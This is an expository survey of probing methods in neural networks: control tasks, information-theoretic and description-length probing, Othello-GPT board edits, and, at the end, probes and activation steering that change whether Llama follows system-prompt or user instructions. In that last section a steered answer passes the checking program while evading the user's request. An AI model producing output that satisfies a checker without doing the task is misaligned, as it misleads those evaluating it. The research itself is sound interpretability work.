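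Krakauer and Ramsey's demand is hard to meet with the evidence from face cells. In 2017 Moeller and colleagues found that electrically stimulating face patches distorted how monkeys saw faces, but stimulating a causal mediator would also do this. A closer parallel to the motion experiment would be to stimulate cells whose axes point towards wider faces, then have the monkey choose the picture that matches what it saw from a set. Chang and Tsao's formula predicts how much wider that face should be, provided that later areas decode the cells' activity as the formula does.

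## Parts of speech in language models and how much the probe itself learns

When a classifier succeeded on brain scans, the main worry was that it might be using a signal the brain doesn't use. People who probed language models came to worry about what the classifier itself learns. A probe is a trained model, so it may find grammar in the activations, or it may learn grammar from its training labels and use the activations only to identify the word.

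Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016 to 2019. Much of the later work in that period studied two language models released in 2018, ELMo and Google's BERT. ELMo has one layer that gives a word the same vector in every sentence and two more that take the surrounding words into account. BERT is a transformer that also uses the words on both sides. A standard task was to predict a word's part of speech from its activation. "Love", for example, is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". Probes on ELMo got about 97% of words right, but probes on networks with random weights did nearly as well.

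### Control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out sentences doesn't expose memorising here, as it normally would, because the same words also appear in the training sentences. A probe that has memorised each word's part of speech, such as "noun" for "city", will do well on new sentences too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore measured how well a probe can learn word labels that have nothing to do with grammar.

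The control task assigns each distinct word in a collection of newspaper sentences one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. Every occurrence of the word gets the same tag, so "city" might be labeled an adverb throughout. The same kind of probe is trained on the same activations with these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which insert a layer of 1,000 intermediate values between the activation and the answer. A multilayer probe therefore has about a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for a linear one. The untrained network in the table applies a layer with random weights to ELMo's word vectors.

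| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | multilayer | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | multilayer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | multilayer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

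On ELMo's first layer, the linear and multilayer probes do equally well on real part-of-speech tags, but the multilayer probe also learns random tags almost perfectly. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo arranges words by part of speech, because the probe could have reached most of that accuracy using activations that merely identified each word. The linear probe's result is better evidence, though it still memorises a lot, scoring 71% on random tags with 45 to choose from.

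On a second task, predicting which other word in the sentence a word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe scored higher on the control (93.0%) than on the task itself (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe, did little to improve selectivity. Shrinking the middle layer from 1,000 values to at most a few dozen worked much better, raising the multilayer probe's selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by 0.1 points.

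Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to question the common finding that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate, but probes on the second are much more selective. Perhaps words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input.

The table also shows a weakness in the method. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If that were strictly true, the same linear probe should score equally well on random tags whatever activations it gets, but its score ranges from 65% to 76%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the same assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags carry no grammatical information, but a probe can learn them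 only if the activations identify the words. A control score therefore reflects both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can tell words apart.

### No layer has more information than the sentence

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the worry about how much the probe itself learns is misconceived. For them, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between activation and label. A probe's loss gives only a lower bound on that quantity, so they recommend using the best probe researchers can train, however complex, to get the tightest bound. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and activations that encode the answer. They also see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words.

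The same approach leads to an awkward theorem. Let S be the sentence, T the tag of one of its words and R the activations that the network computes from S. The information that S and R together carry about T can be split in two ways:

I(T; S,R) = I(T;S) + I(T;R|S) = I(T;R) + I(T;S|R)

Once we know S, R tells us nothing more, because the network computes R from S and nothing else. So I(T;R|S) is zero, which leaves

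I(T;S) = I(T;R) + I(T;S|R)

The last term can't be negative, so I(T;R) is at most I(T;S). This is the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing a signal never adds information about anything. If no two sentences produce the same activations, then R determines S, so the last term is zero and the activations contain exactly as much information about the tag as the sentence does.

In a set of four equally common sentences, "walk" might be a noun in two and a verb in two. Each sentence determines the word's part-of-speech tag, which carries one bit of information. A network that gave each sentence a different activation would preserve the whole bit, even if it chose the activations at random. It could lose information about the tag only by giving different sentences the same activation. If one noun sentence and one verb sentence shared an activation, half a bit would remain.

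The argument works for any property of the text. The activations also contain all the information needed to determine whether a sentence has a prime number of letters, but nobody would say that BERT represents that. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the activations.

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag is 3.61 bits. Probes reduced it to 0.23 bits using BERT's activations and 0.39 using fastText's vectors. In Turkish, however, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. BERT's activations can't actually contain less information about the tag, since each activation determines the word and hence its fastText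 vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from limited data, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. Their figures partly measure how hard the information is to extract, and they recommend that researchers study this "ease of extraction" directly.

### Are all inputs still there?

For BERT, the claim that every sentence gets its own activations was an assumption, which seemed safe because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers such as GPT-2. The paper shows that the function from a prompt to the last layer's activation at its last token is almost surely injective, meaning that, with probability one, no two prompts give the same activation.

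The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. With the smooth operations that transformers typically use, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of falling in that set, and the proof also shows that a finite number of training steps can't move them into it.

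The result extends to earlier layers. If two different prompts produced identical activations at every position in layer 5, their last activations would also be identical, which would contradict the result. So each layer, taken as a whole, retains the entire prompt. Single operations inside the network do map different vectors to the same output, so *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) calls language models invertible only for inputs made of real tokens.

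Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair that produced the same activations. They also recovered prompts from activations. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their program works through the prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until one reproduces the activation at that position. Given GPT-2's activations at every position in one layer, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

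The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation made of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17. Prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible activations at a single position, so some of them must share an activation. Ordinary sentences are much shorter, so rounding doesn't resolve the problem the theorem raises for probing them.

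Nikolaou and colleagues write that injectivity gives probing a sound foundation, because a failed probe can no longer mean that the information is missing. But by the same reasoning, we already know the information is there, so a successful probe adds no evidence that it is. If a property counts as decodable whenever some function can recover it, every property of the prompt is decodable from every layer. The test is informative only if it limits which functions count or how much effort they may take.

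### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

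In the online version of the method, they avoid sending the probe by training identical copies as they go. With K possible labels, Alice sends the first block at log₂ K bits per label. Both then train a probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The description length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1)

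where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are eight words and four possible tags. The tags for the first two words take two bits each to send. If a probe trained on those words gives the right tag a probability of 1/2 for each of the next two, their tags take one bit each. If a probe trained on all four words gives the right tag a probability of 0.9 for each of the last four, their tags take about 0.6 bits in total. All eight tags then take about 6.6 bits, compared with 16 without a probe. If every word were new and had a random tag, training wouldn't help, and the total would stay at about 16 bits.

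A short description therefore means that a probe can learn the rule from few examples. In ELMo's bottom layer, which ignores context, the multilayer probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so by accuracy alone the activations seem to encode the random tags better. But the real tags had a shorter description, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random tags. In the next layer up, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. A second version of the method, which directly includes the probe's weights in the description length, gave similar results and pruned the probes for real tags to a fraction of the size of those for random tags.

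Alice and Bob still have to agree in advance on the type of probe, how to train it and where to divide the data. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings. Description length ranked real tags above random ones in all ten, while accuracy on the bottom layer got the order wrong in eight. This consistency is reassuring, but all ten probes had one or two hidden layers, and a very different kind of probe might learn other rules easily.

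### Information that a given probe can use

A second answer changes the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, an enemy's encrypted messages contain as much information about his plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt them. To someone who can't break the code they are worthless. The new measure therefore names a family V of allowed predictors and considers only what they can do:

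I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss any predictor in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest achievable without X.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The word is a noun if the numbers are equal and a verb if they differ. The mutual information between the activation and the part of speech is one bit. But no straight line separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0), so a linear probe can do no better than assign each part of speech a probability of 50% every time. The information usable by linear probes is therefore zero. If the next layer adds a third number that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 otherwise, the usable information rises to one bit. Computation can thus create usable information, which gives a way to measure the rearranging that Alain and Bengio saw in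 later layers. Unlike mutual information, usable information can also differ depending on which variable is used to predict the other.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this theory to answer Pimentel. They accept the theorem and conclude that probing was never meant to measure mutual information. They also return to ELMo's two layers, with a method that separates part of speech from word identity. One probe gets the word's context-free vector together with the activation, and a second gets the context-free vector alone. The difference between their scores measures what the activation adds to knowing the word. An ordinary comparison with the context-free vector had given 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent deficit was in information that the word alone already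 provides.

This is much like testing for ripeness among green apples only. It rules out one alternative explanation, that the activation merely identifies the word, and shows that both layers provide some information about grammar beyond the word's identity. Ruling out other explanations, such as that the activation identifies the neighbouring words, would require separate baselines.

The experimenter also has to choose V. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and the prime-number property again counts as present. A property stored in the two-number arrangement above doesn't count as present if V contains only linear probes. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property and decline to recommend a family. They add that description length involves a similar choice. Brain researchers face the same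 question when they decide whether to allow nonlinear decoders.

One could try to settle this by asking what information the rest of the network can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) says that usable information quantifies what downstream models can exploit. But that holds only for downstream models in the chosen family, so a result for linear probes need not apply to a transformer's later layers. Even if those layers can use the information, finding out whether they do takes interventions like those on the Othello network.

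### Controls in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2019 control task in nearly its original form. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns a random part of speech to each word in the dataset and reports selectivity. It says selectivity isolates the language model's contribution, which is too generous because control scores also depend on the activations. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe. Whether a control changes the labels or the activations may matter less than it once seemed, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as they are random.

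Other studies have adapted the control to test for the shortcut that most threatens their results. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes use activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching one of them in will lead to a successful answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position can't help distinguish them. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

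In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) test how well probes can reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. As controls, they compare each trained layer with a random one of the same shape, repeat the test with shuffled targets, and use probes ranging from linear to very wide. Wider probes often recovered more, so the study treats the amount recovered as a property of the layer and probe together. But in 18 of the 20 cases tested, the linear probe and the widest one agreed on whether the trained or random layer preserved more of its input.

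## The board in a network that plays Othello

Probes for grammar don't show what a language model would do differently if it had stored a different part of speech. In a board game, the rules determine exactly which moves are legal, so a researcher who edits an activation to change the represented state of one square can work out in advance which predicted moves should appear and which should disappear.

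In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a square can switch between black and white many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. It has eight layers, 512 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games,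 the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

### The first probes

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation after a given move. The table shows the lowest error rate at any layer.

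| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (two layers) | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. One that could distinguish empty squares from filled ones but guessed the colour would be wrong half as often, or 23.5% of the time. The linear probes all come close to this figure. Even a probe trained on the untrained network's activations can distinguish empty squares from filled ones, because a square outside the centre is filled if and only if its token appears in the list of moves.

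The nonlinear probe does far better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the probe may have computed the board itself. The untrained network is a control for this. Its activations almost certainly preserve the list of moves, so a probe that could work out the board from the moves should have succeeded there too, yet the probe's error rate there was 25.4%. Random weights might leave the moves in a form that is harder to read, so the control isn't conclusive, but it makes it unlikely that the probe computed most of the board itself.

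### "Mine" and "yours"

The probe probably did little of the computation, though. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the network trained on random games and changed only the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so a black disc's label changed every turn. Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

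Linear probes probably fail on the old labels for the same reason they failed in the earlier example, where a word was a noun if two numbers were equal and a verb if they differed. Suppose one number in the activation records whether a disc is "mine" and another whether it is black's turn. The disc is black if both are true or both are false, and white otherwise. No linear rule can separate black discs from white ones here, but a nonlinear probe can, because its middle layer can combine the two numbers.

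Li and colleagues had concluded that the network's representation of the board was inherently nonlinear, but that conclusion doesn't hold with the new labels. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem the obvious labels to a person watching the game. The new labels describe the board from the current player's side, which suits the task better because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

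The success of the "mine" and "yours" labels is evidence about the network, even though the result depends heavily on the choice of labels. The two sets of labels contain the same information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other, so mutual information doesn't distinguish them. But the same kind of probe, given the same activations, fails with one set and succeeds with the other on games it hasn't seen. Choosing labels can't create that difference unless the activations are arranged in a way that fits one set. This is evidence only about which distinctions a linear rule can read from the network.

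Whether the network itself uses a linear rule is a further question. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may be up to the observer. But if the model's next step divides by the neuron's value, as Newton's law divides by squared distance, then the model uses squared distance. Deciding between the labels therefore requires looking at what later parts of the network do.

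Some of this evidence doesn't depend on training a probe for colour. In Othello-GPT, some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier positions, take information only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's, alternating with each turn. Nanda and colleagues also used the network's weights to calculate what the first layer's heads add to an activation when somebody plays on a given square. They compared this with the probe's "empty" direction for that square and found that the two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 means exactly opposite. Apart from its sign, the direction that the probe learned from labels thus largely matches one that the network's weights produce.

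### Changing a square

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board by changing one square at a time. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a row are "mine", "yours" and empty. The current player can play on the empty square, because that traps the disc in the middle. If the middle disc becomes "mine", there is nothing to trap along that row, so the move is illegal unless it traps a disc along another line.

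Their method runs the training of a probe in reverse. Training changes the probe's weights to fit the labels, but here the probe stays fixed and the activation x changes to fit a board with one altered square:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L measures the gap between the probe's output and the desired board, and α is the step size. The researchers repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers also draw on unedited activations. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour, and the change lasted only after further edits.

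They then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. If the legal moves are C3, D6 and E3 and the top three predictions are C3, D6 and F5, there are two errors. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Errors come in pairs, because each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so the predictions were perfect in at least 94% of cases.

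A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. This result is stronger because a network that had learned only which legal moves follow which lists of moves would have no basis for predicting legal moves on a board that no list of moves leads to.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could make the edit by adding a multiple of one direction ("mine", "yours" or "empty") to the activation at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they removed a disc. If later layers used a complicated function of the activation to determine a square's state, adding a single direction would be unlikely to work this well.

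Li and colleagues also altered the squares one by one to see which affected the top prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always just the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares affected it too, as one would expect if the network had learned something about which legal moves experts choose.

### Harding's three conditions

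Harding proposes experimental tests for information, use and misrepresentation, and Othello-GPT is a good case for trying them. For activations to carry information about a property, a probe must predict that property with low loss on held-out inputs. The probe is essential to the definition because, in Harding's words, "individual messages are only informative relative to a decoding scheme". Both sets of labels meet this condition, since the nonlinear probe predicts colour well.

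To test for use, Harding asks what would happen if an activation carried less information about the property for the layers that receive it. Nobody can directly observe how those layers decode the activation, so she uses probes to stand in for the ways they might. She suggests that these probes should usually be linear and no larger than necessary. Under that restriction, the test can be run for "mine" and "yours" but not for black and white, because no probe for black and white succeeds.

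The first intervention, which Harding calls ablating, makes every such probe less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here h is the activation, a is the change, g is a probe and H is the entropy of its output. Suppose a probe gives "mine" a probability of 0.98 and the other two labels 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.16 bits. Ablation might raise it to 1.58 bits, at which point all three labels are equally likely. Meanwhile, probes for every other property should give nearly the same output as before. If the predicted moves get worse, the network was using the information. (Ablation can also miss redundant directions, a problem that arises with conflicting instructions.)

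The Othello edits made the probe assign high probability to a false label, whereas ablation would leave it uncertain about the true one. Even removing a disc meant replacing it with a definite "empty". Harding's framework allows for such edits, and they provide a more demanding test than ablation because experimenters can predict exactly which moves should replace which, not just that performance will drop. The harder requirement is to leave every other property unchanged. This is impossible if taken literally, because changing the owner of one disc also changes how many discs each player has, and Harding accepts that experimenters will have to relax it. A reasonable version for Othello is that the other 63 squares stay the same. The low error rates suggest that they mostly did, since disturbing neighbouring squares would often have produced the wrong moves.

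For misrepresentation, the second intervention corrects the activation by moving the probes towards the true label p:

D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the true label is certain, D equals −log₂ of the probability the probe gives that label. Raising this probability from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces D from 3.3 bits to 0.15 bits. If the correction improves the network's output, the original activation misrepresented the square.

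Othello-GPT meets this condition for errors that researchers introduce. Editing an activation leads it to predict moves that are illegal in the actual game, and undoing the edit would improve the predictions. Errors that arise without editing would be better evidence, and the championship network should make many of them, since about one in twenty of its top predictions is illegal. Researchers could look for games in which the probe gets a disc's owner wrong and the network predicts an illegal move that would be legal if the probe were right. If editing the activation to correct the disc's owner stopped the network from predicting that move, the error would be the network's and not just the probe's.

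Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate late in the game, and that from around the thirtieth move the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. If the probe gets a square wrong but the network's moves are right, correcting the activation can't improve the moves, so by Harding's definition the activation doesn't misrepresent the square. Perhaps most empty squares are legal moves by then, and a simpler calculation is enough. Editing the board in the network's activations in late positions still left only 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the board has some influence even then. Harding treats representation as a matter of degree, which suits a network that relies on the board more at some stages than at others.

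### Does the network have beliefs about the board?

The philosopher David Chalmers draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that researchers should look for propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, and not only for concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers says that Othello-GPT in effect has attitudes to propositions such as "there is a black tile on e4". He answers the objection that correlations are easy to find by saying that the edits strengthen the case, because the network's moves then suit the altered board.

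Chalmers uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for states that represent something about the world but need not be beliefs in the ordinary sense. He thinks that even a thermostat has them. But he doesn't mean that the network has a mind. He also differs from Harding on misrepresentation. He thinks that information and use help determine what a state represents, and he treats the possibility of error as a standard that any good theory of content has to meet.

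The experiments support Chalmers's claim about contents better than his claim about attitudes. He stresses the difference between believing a proposition, having it as a goal and supposing it. Othello-GPT's board works somewhat like a belief, in that the network's predictions fit whatever the board contains. But nobody has shown that the network has states that work like goals or suppositions, so there is little to contrast a belief with.

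It is also unclear which proposition the network has an attitude to. The linear probes decode "the current player has a disc on E4", which means a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. The link between tokens and squares comes from outside the network, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) lists it among the conventions that connect the model to the game. Reflecting an Othello board across the diagonal through A1 and H8 turns every legal game into another legal game, with A4 and D1 exchanged. A network trained on random games can therefore have the board's structure but cannot learn which of these two squares a given token names.

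Chalmers's larger aim is "thought logging", a running record of everything a system currently judges or wants. He notes that probes are a limited tool for this because each proposition needs its own probe. A log of Othello-GPT's board would need 192 probes, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, and someone would have to choose them all in advance. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes can also detect which discs the latest move flipped, but a log would include this only if someone had thought to look for it.

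### A board or a collection of local rules

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the case as a choice between superficial statistics and a continuously maintained representation of the board. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, suggests that the network may fit neither description and may instead compute its answers with many separate rules, each covering a small set of situations, rather than one general procedure.

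However, a network can use local rules and still compute a board. Any program that works out an Othello board applies small rules about particular squares, and Othello-GPT especially needs them because it passes information forward through only eight layers. It can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time, so it has to reach the current board by shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which looks for neurons that follow simple rules, still describes the network as working in two steps, from moves to board and from board to legal moves. The important question is whether the results of the local rules combine into states that the second step uses in the same way, whatever produced them. The edits to impossible boards are good evidence that they do.

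In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious doubt, about what happens outside the original task. When several descriptions of a game's state can be read from the activations, an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses. They tested this by looking at how networks learn a new task. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, retrained the network on a small sample and looked at its answers for other games. If the network generalises by board, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board by different routes, each time the experiment is repeated with new labels. It should often give different answers for games that reach different boards.

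They scored each of these tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not improved the first tendency and had weakened the second. For Mamba, another kind of network, learning Othello raised the first score from 0.30 to 0.68 but lowered the second from 0.93 to 0.73.

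Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Two boards can differ in a corner disc that doesn't affect the current legal moves, and telling them apart doesn't immediately help a network trained only to predict the next move. Every type of network they tested gave more similar answers for different boards when the boards had the same legal moves.

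A weakness of this comparison is that boards with the same legal moves probably also share many discs, so a network that stored every square faithfully and gave similar answers to similar boards might show the same pattern. Random labels are also an odd way to test such a network, since they require it to treat boards that differ by a single disc as unrelated.

In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to output the whole board. Even when the board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Random errors would rarely leave the legal moves unchanged. In the benchmark built by Li and colleagues, changing a single square gave an unedited network more than two and a half errors on average. The retrained networks seem to have made their mistakes mainly in squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next.

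These findings fit the probe results if the network stores the whole board, but some squares better than others. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the bias towards legal moves to the part of the training signal that rewards features for helping to predict the next move. Training also supports tracking squares that don't affect the next move, in two ways. One is pre-caching, where the network stores information about a disc because it may matter several moves later. The other is circuit sharing, where the same machinery tracks a square whether or not it affects the next move.

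*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defends the original claim with evidence from seven language models, reporting up to 99% accuracy in matching their activations to the board without labelled examples. This answers the worry that researchers' labels create the board, but it doesn't show which squares the network uses. The existing editing experiments can't show this either, because they measure only the effect on the next prediction. A better test would change a disc that affects no legal move now but will affect one two moves later, repeat the change at every position until then, and check whether the later prediction follows the altered disc.

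## Conflicting instructions, where accurate probes point in different directions

In the Othello network, the directions that linear probes used to read the board also worked for editing it. But in a study of how chatbots resolve conflicting instructions, the direction that best separated the outcomes had almost no effect on them when used for editing.

A chatbot takes instructions from a system prompt, which a developer writes, and from the user's messages. These can conflict, as when the system prompt asks for plain English and the user asks for JSON, a data format meant for programs. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, each with a program that checks which one an answer follows. They tested eight models on the pairs, putting each instruction sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's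 message. Developers usually want models to follow the system prompt when the two conflict, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, did so only 10% of the time.

### Three probes for one outcome

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which instruction Llama would follow. The probes used its activation at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. One method takes the average activation in trials where the model followed the system prompt and subtracts the average in trials where it followed the user:

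d = μ₊ − μ₋

Another corrects this difference of means for the way the numbers in an activation vary together:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies within the two groups of trials and how closely each pair of numbers varies together. They also used logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

Accuracy was averaged over the two outcomes, so guessing would score 0.5. The best accuracy at any layer was 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.97 for the corrected difference and 0.92 for logistic regression. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 0.5.

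They also trained a classifier without activations. Its only inputs were which conflict a prompt contained, how the prompt worded each side's demand and which instruction was in the system prompt, and it scored 0.80. The difference of means therefore added almost nothing beyond these details. The corrected difference beat the classifier by 17 points, but the classifier may be too weak a baseline. It gives each detail a separate weight, so it can't learn a separate preference for each conflict, such as plain English over JSON regardless of which instruction is in the system prompt. Some of the 17 points could come from a probe learning such preferences.

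The probes' directions were very different. The average absolute cosine similarity between the corrected difference and logistic regression was 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees. Between the corrected difference and the plain difference of means, it was 0.02, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space.

The decoding rule also did badly on the stability test. On two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on another averaged 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 when tested on the same category. Probes trained at the end of the system prompt performed close to chance at other positions.

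### What steering did

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers steered it by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it wrote. They tested Llama on four conflicts and excluded broken text from the score. In one setting, 98.3% of the answers were endless repetitions. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of the remaining answers.

At layer 12, the corrected difference separated the outcomes in these four conflicts better than any other direction, but steering along it raised the figure only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with a logistic-regression probe trained on all the conflicts together also had little effect. Four logistic-regression probes, one for each conflict, gave between 11% and 26%. The average of their directions gave 39.5% at the same steering strength and 53.0% at a higher one. Balp-Straffon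 and colleagues report no steering along the difference of means, the least accurate probe, so nobody knows whether it would have steered better.

The average direction affects what the model does, but what it represents is less clear. In one trial, the system prompt required the present tense, while the user asked for tips on saving money, written in the past tense. The model wrote in the past tense without steering, but when steered it wrote, in the future tense, that the user would not be able to find any practical ways to save. The checking program looked only for past-tense verbs, so it counted this as obeying the system prompt. In that trial, the direction could equally have stood for "don't do what the user asks".

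### Two copies of the same number

Accurate probes can point in different directions because an activation contains the same information twice. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are always equal. Both are 1 when the model will follow the system prompt and −1 when it will follow the user. Probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then agree on the score of every activation, although the first two directions are at right angles. More data in which h₁ and h₂ are equal can't show which probe to prefer.

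The choice of probe matters when someone edits the activation. Suppose the next layer reads only h₁, and the activation is (−1, −1). Adding twice the weights (1, 0) gives (1, −1), which makes the next layer give priority to the system prompt. Adding twice (0, 1) gives (−1, 1), which leaves h₁ unchanged and so has no effect on that layer. Adding twice (0.5, 0.5) gives (0, 0), which favors neither instruction.

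If both weights start at zero, ordinary training would produce (0.5, 0.5). Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the matching number in the activation, and the two numbers are the same, so the weights stay equal. The probe's direction then reflects how the probe was trained, not which number the network uses.

### Weights that cancel noise

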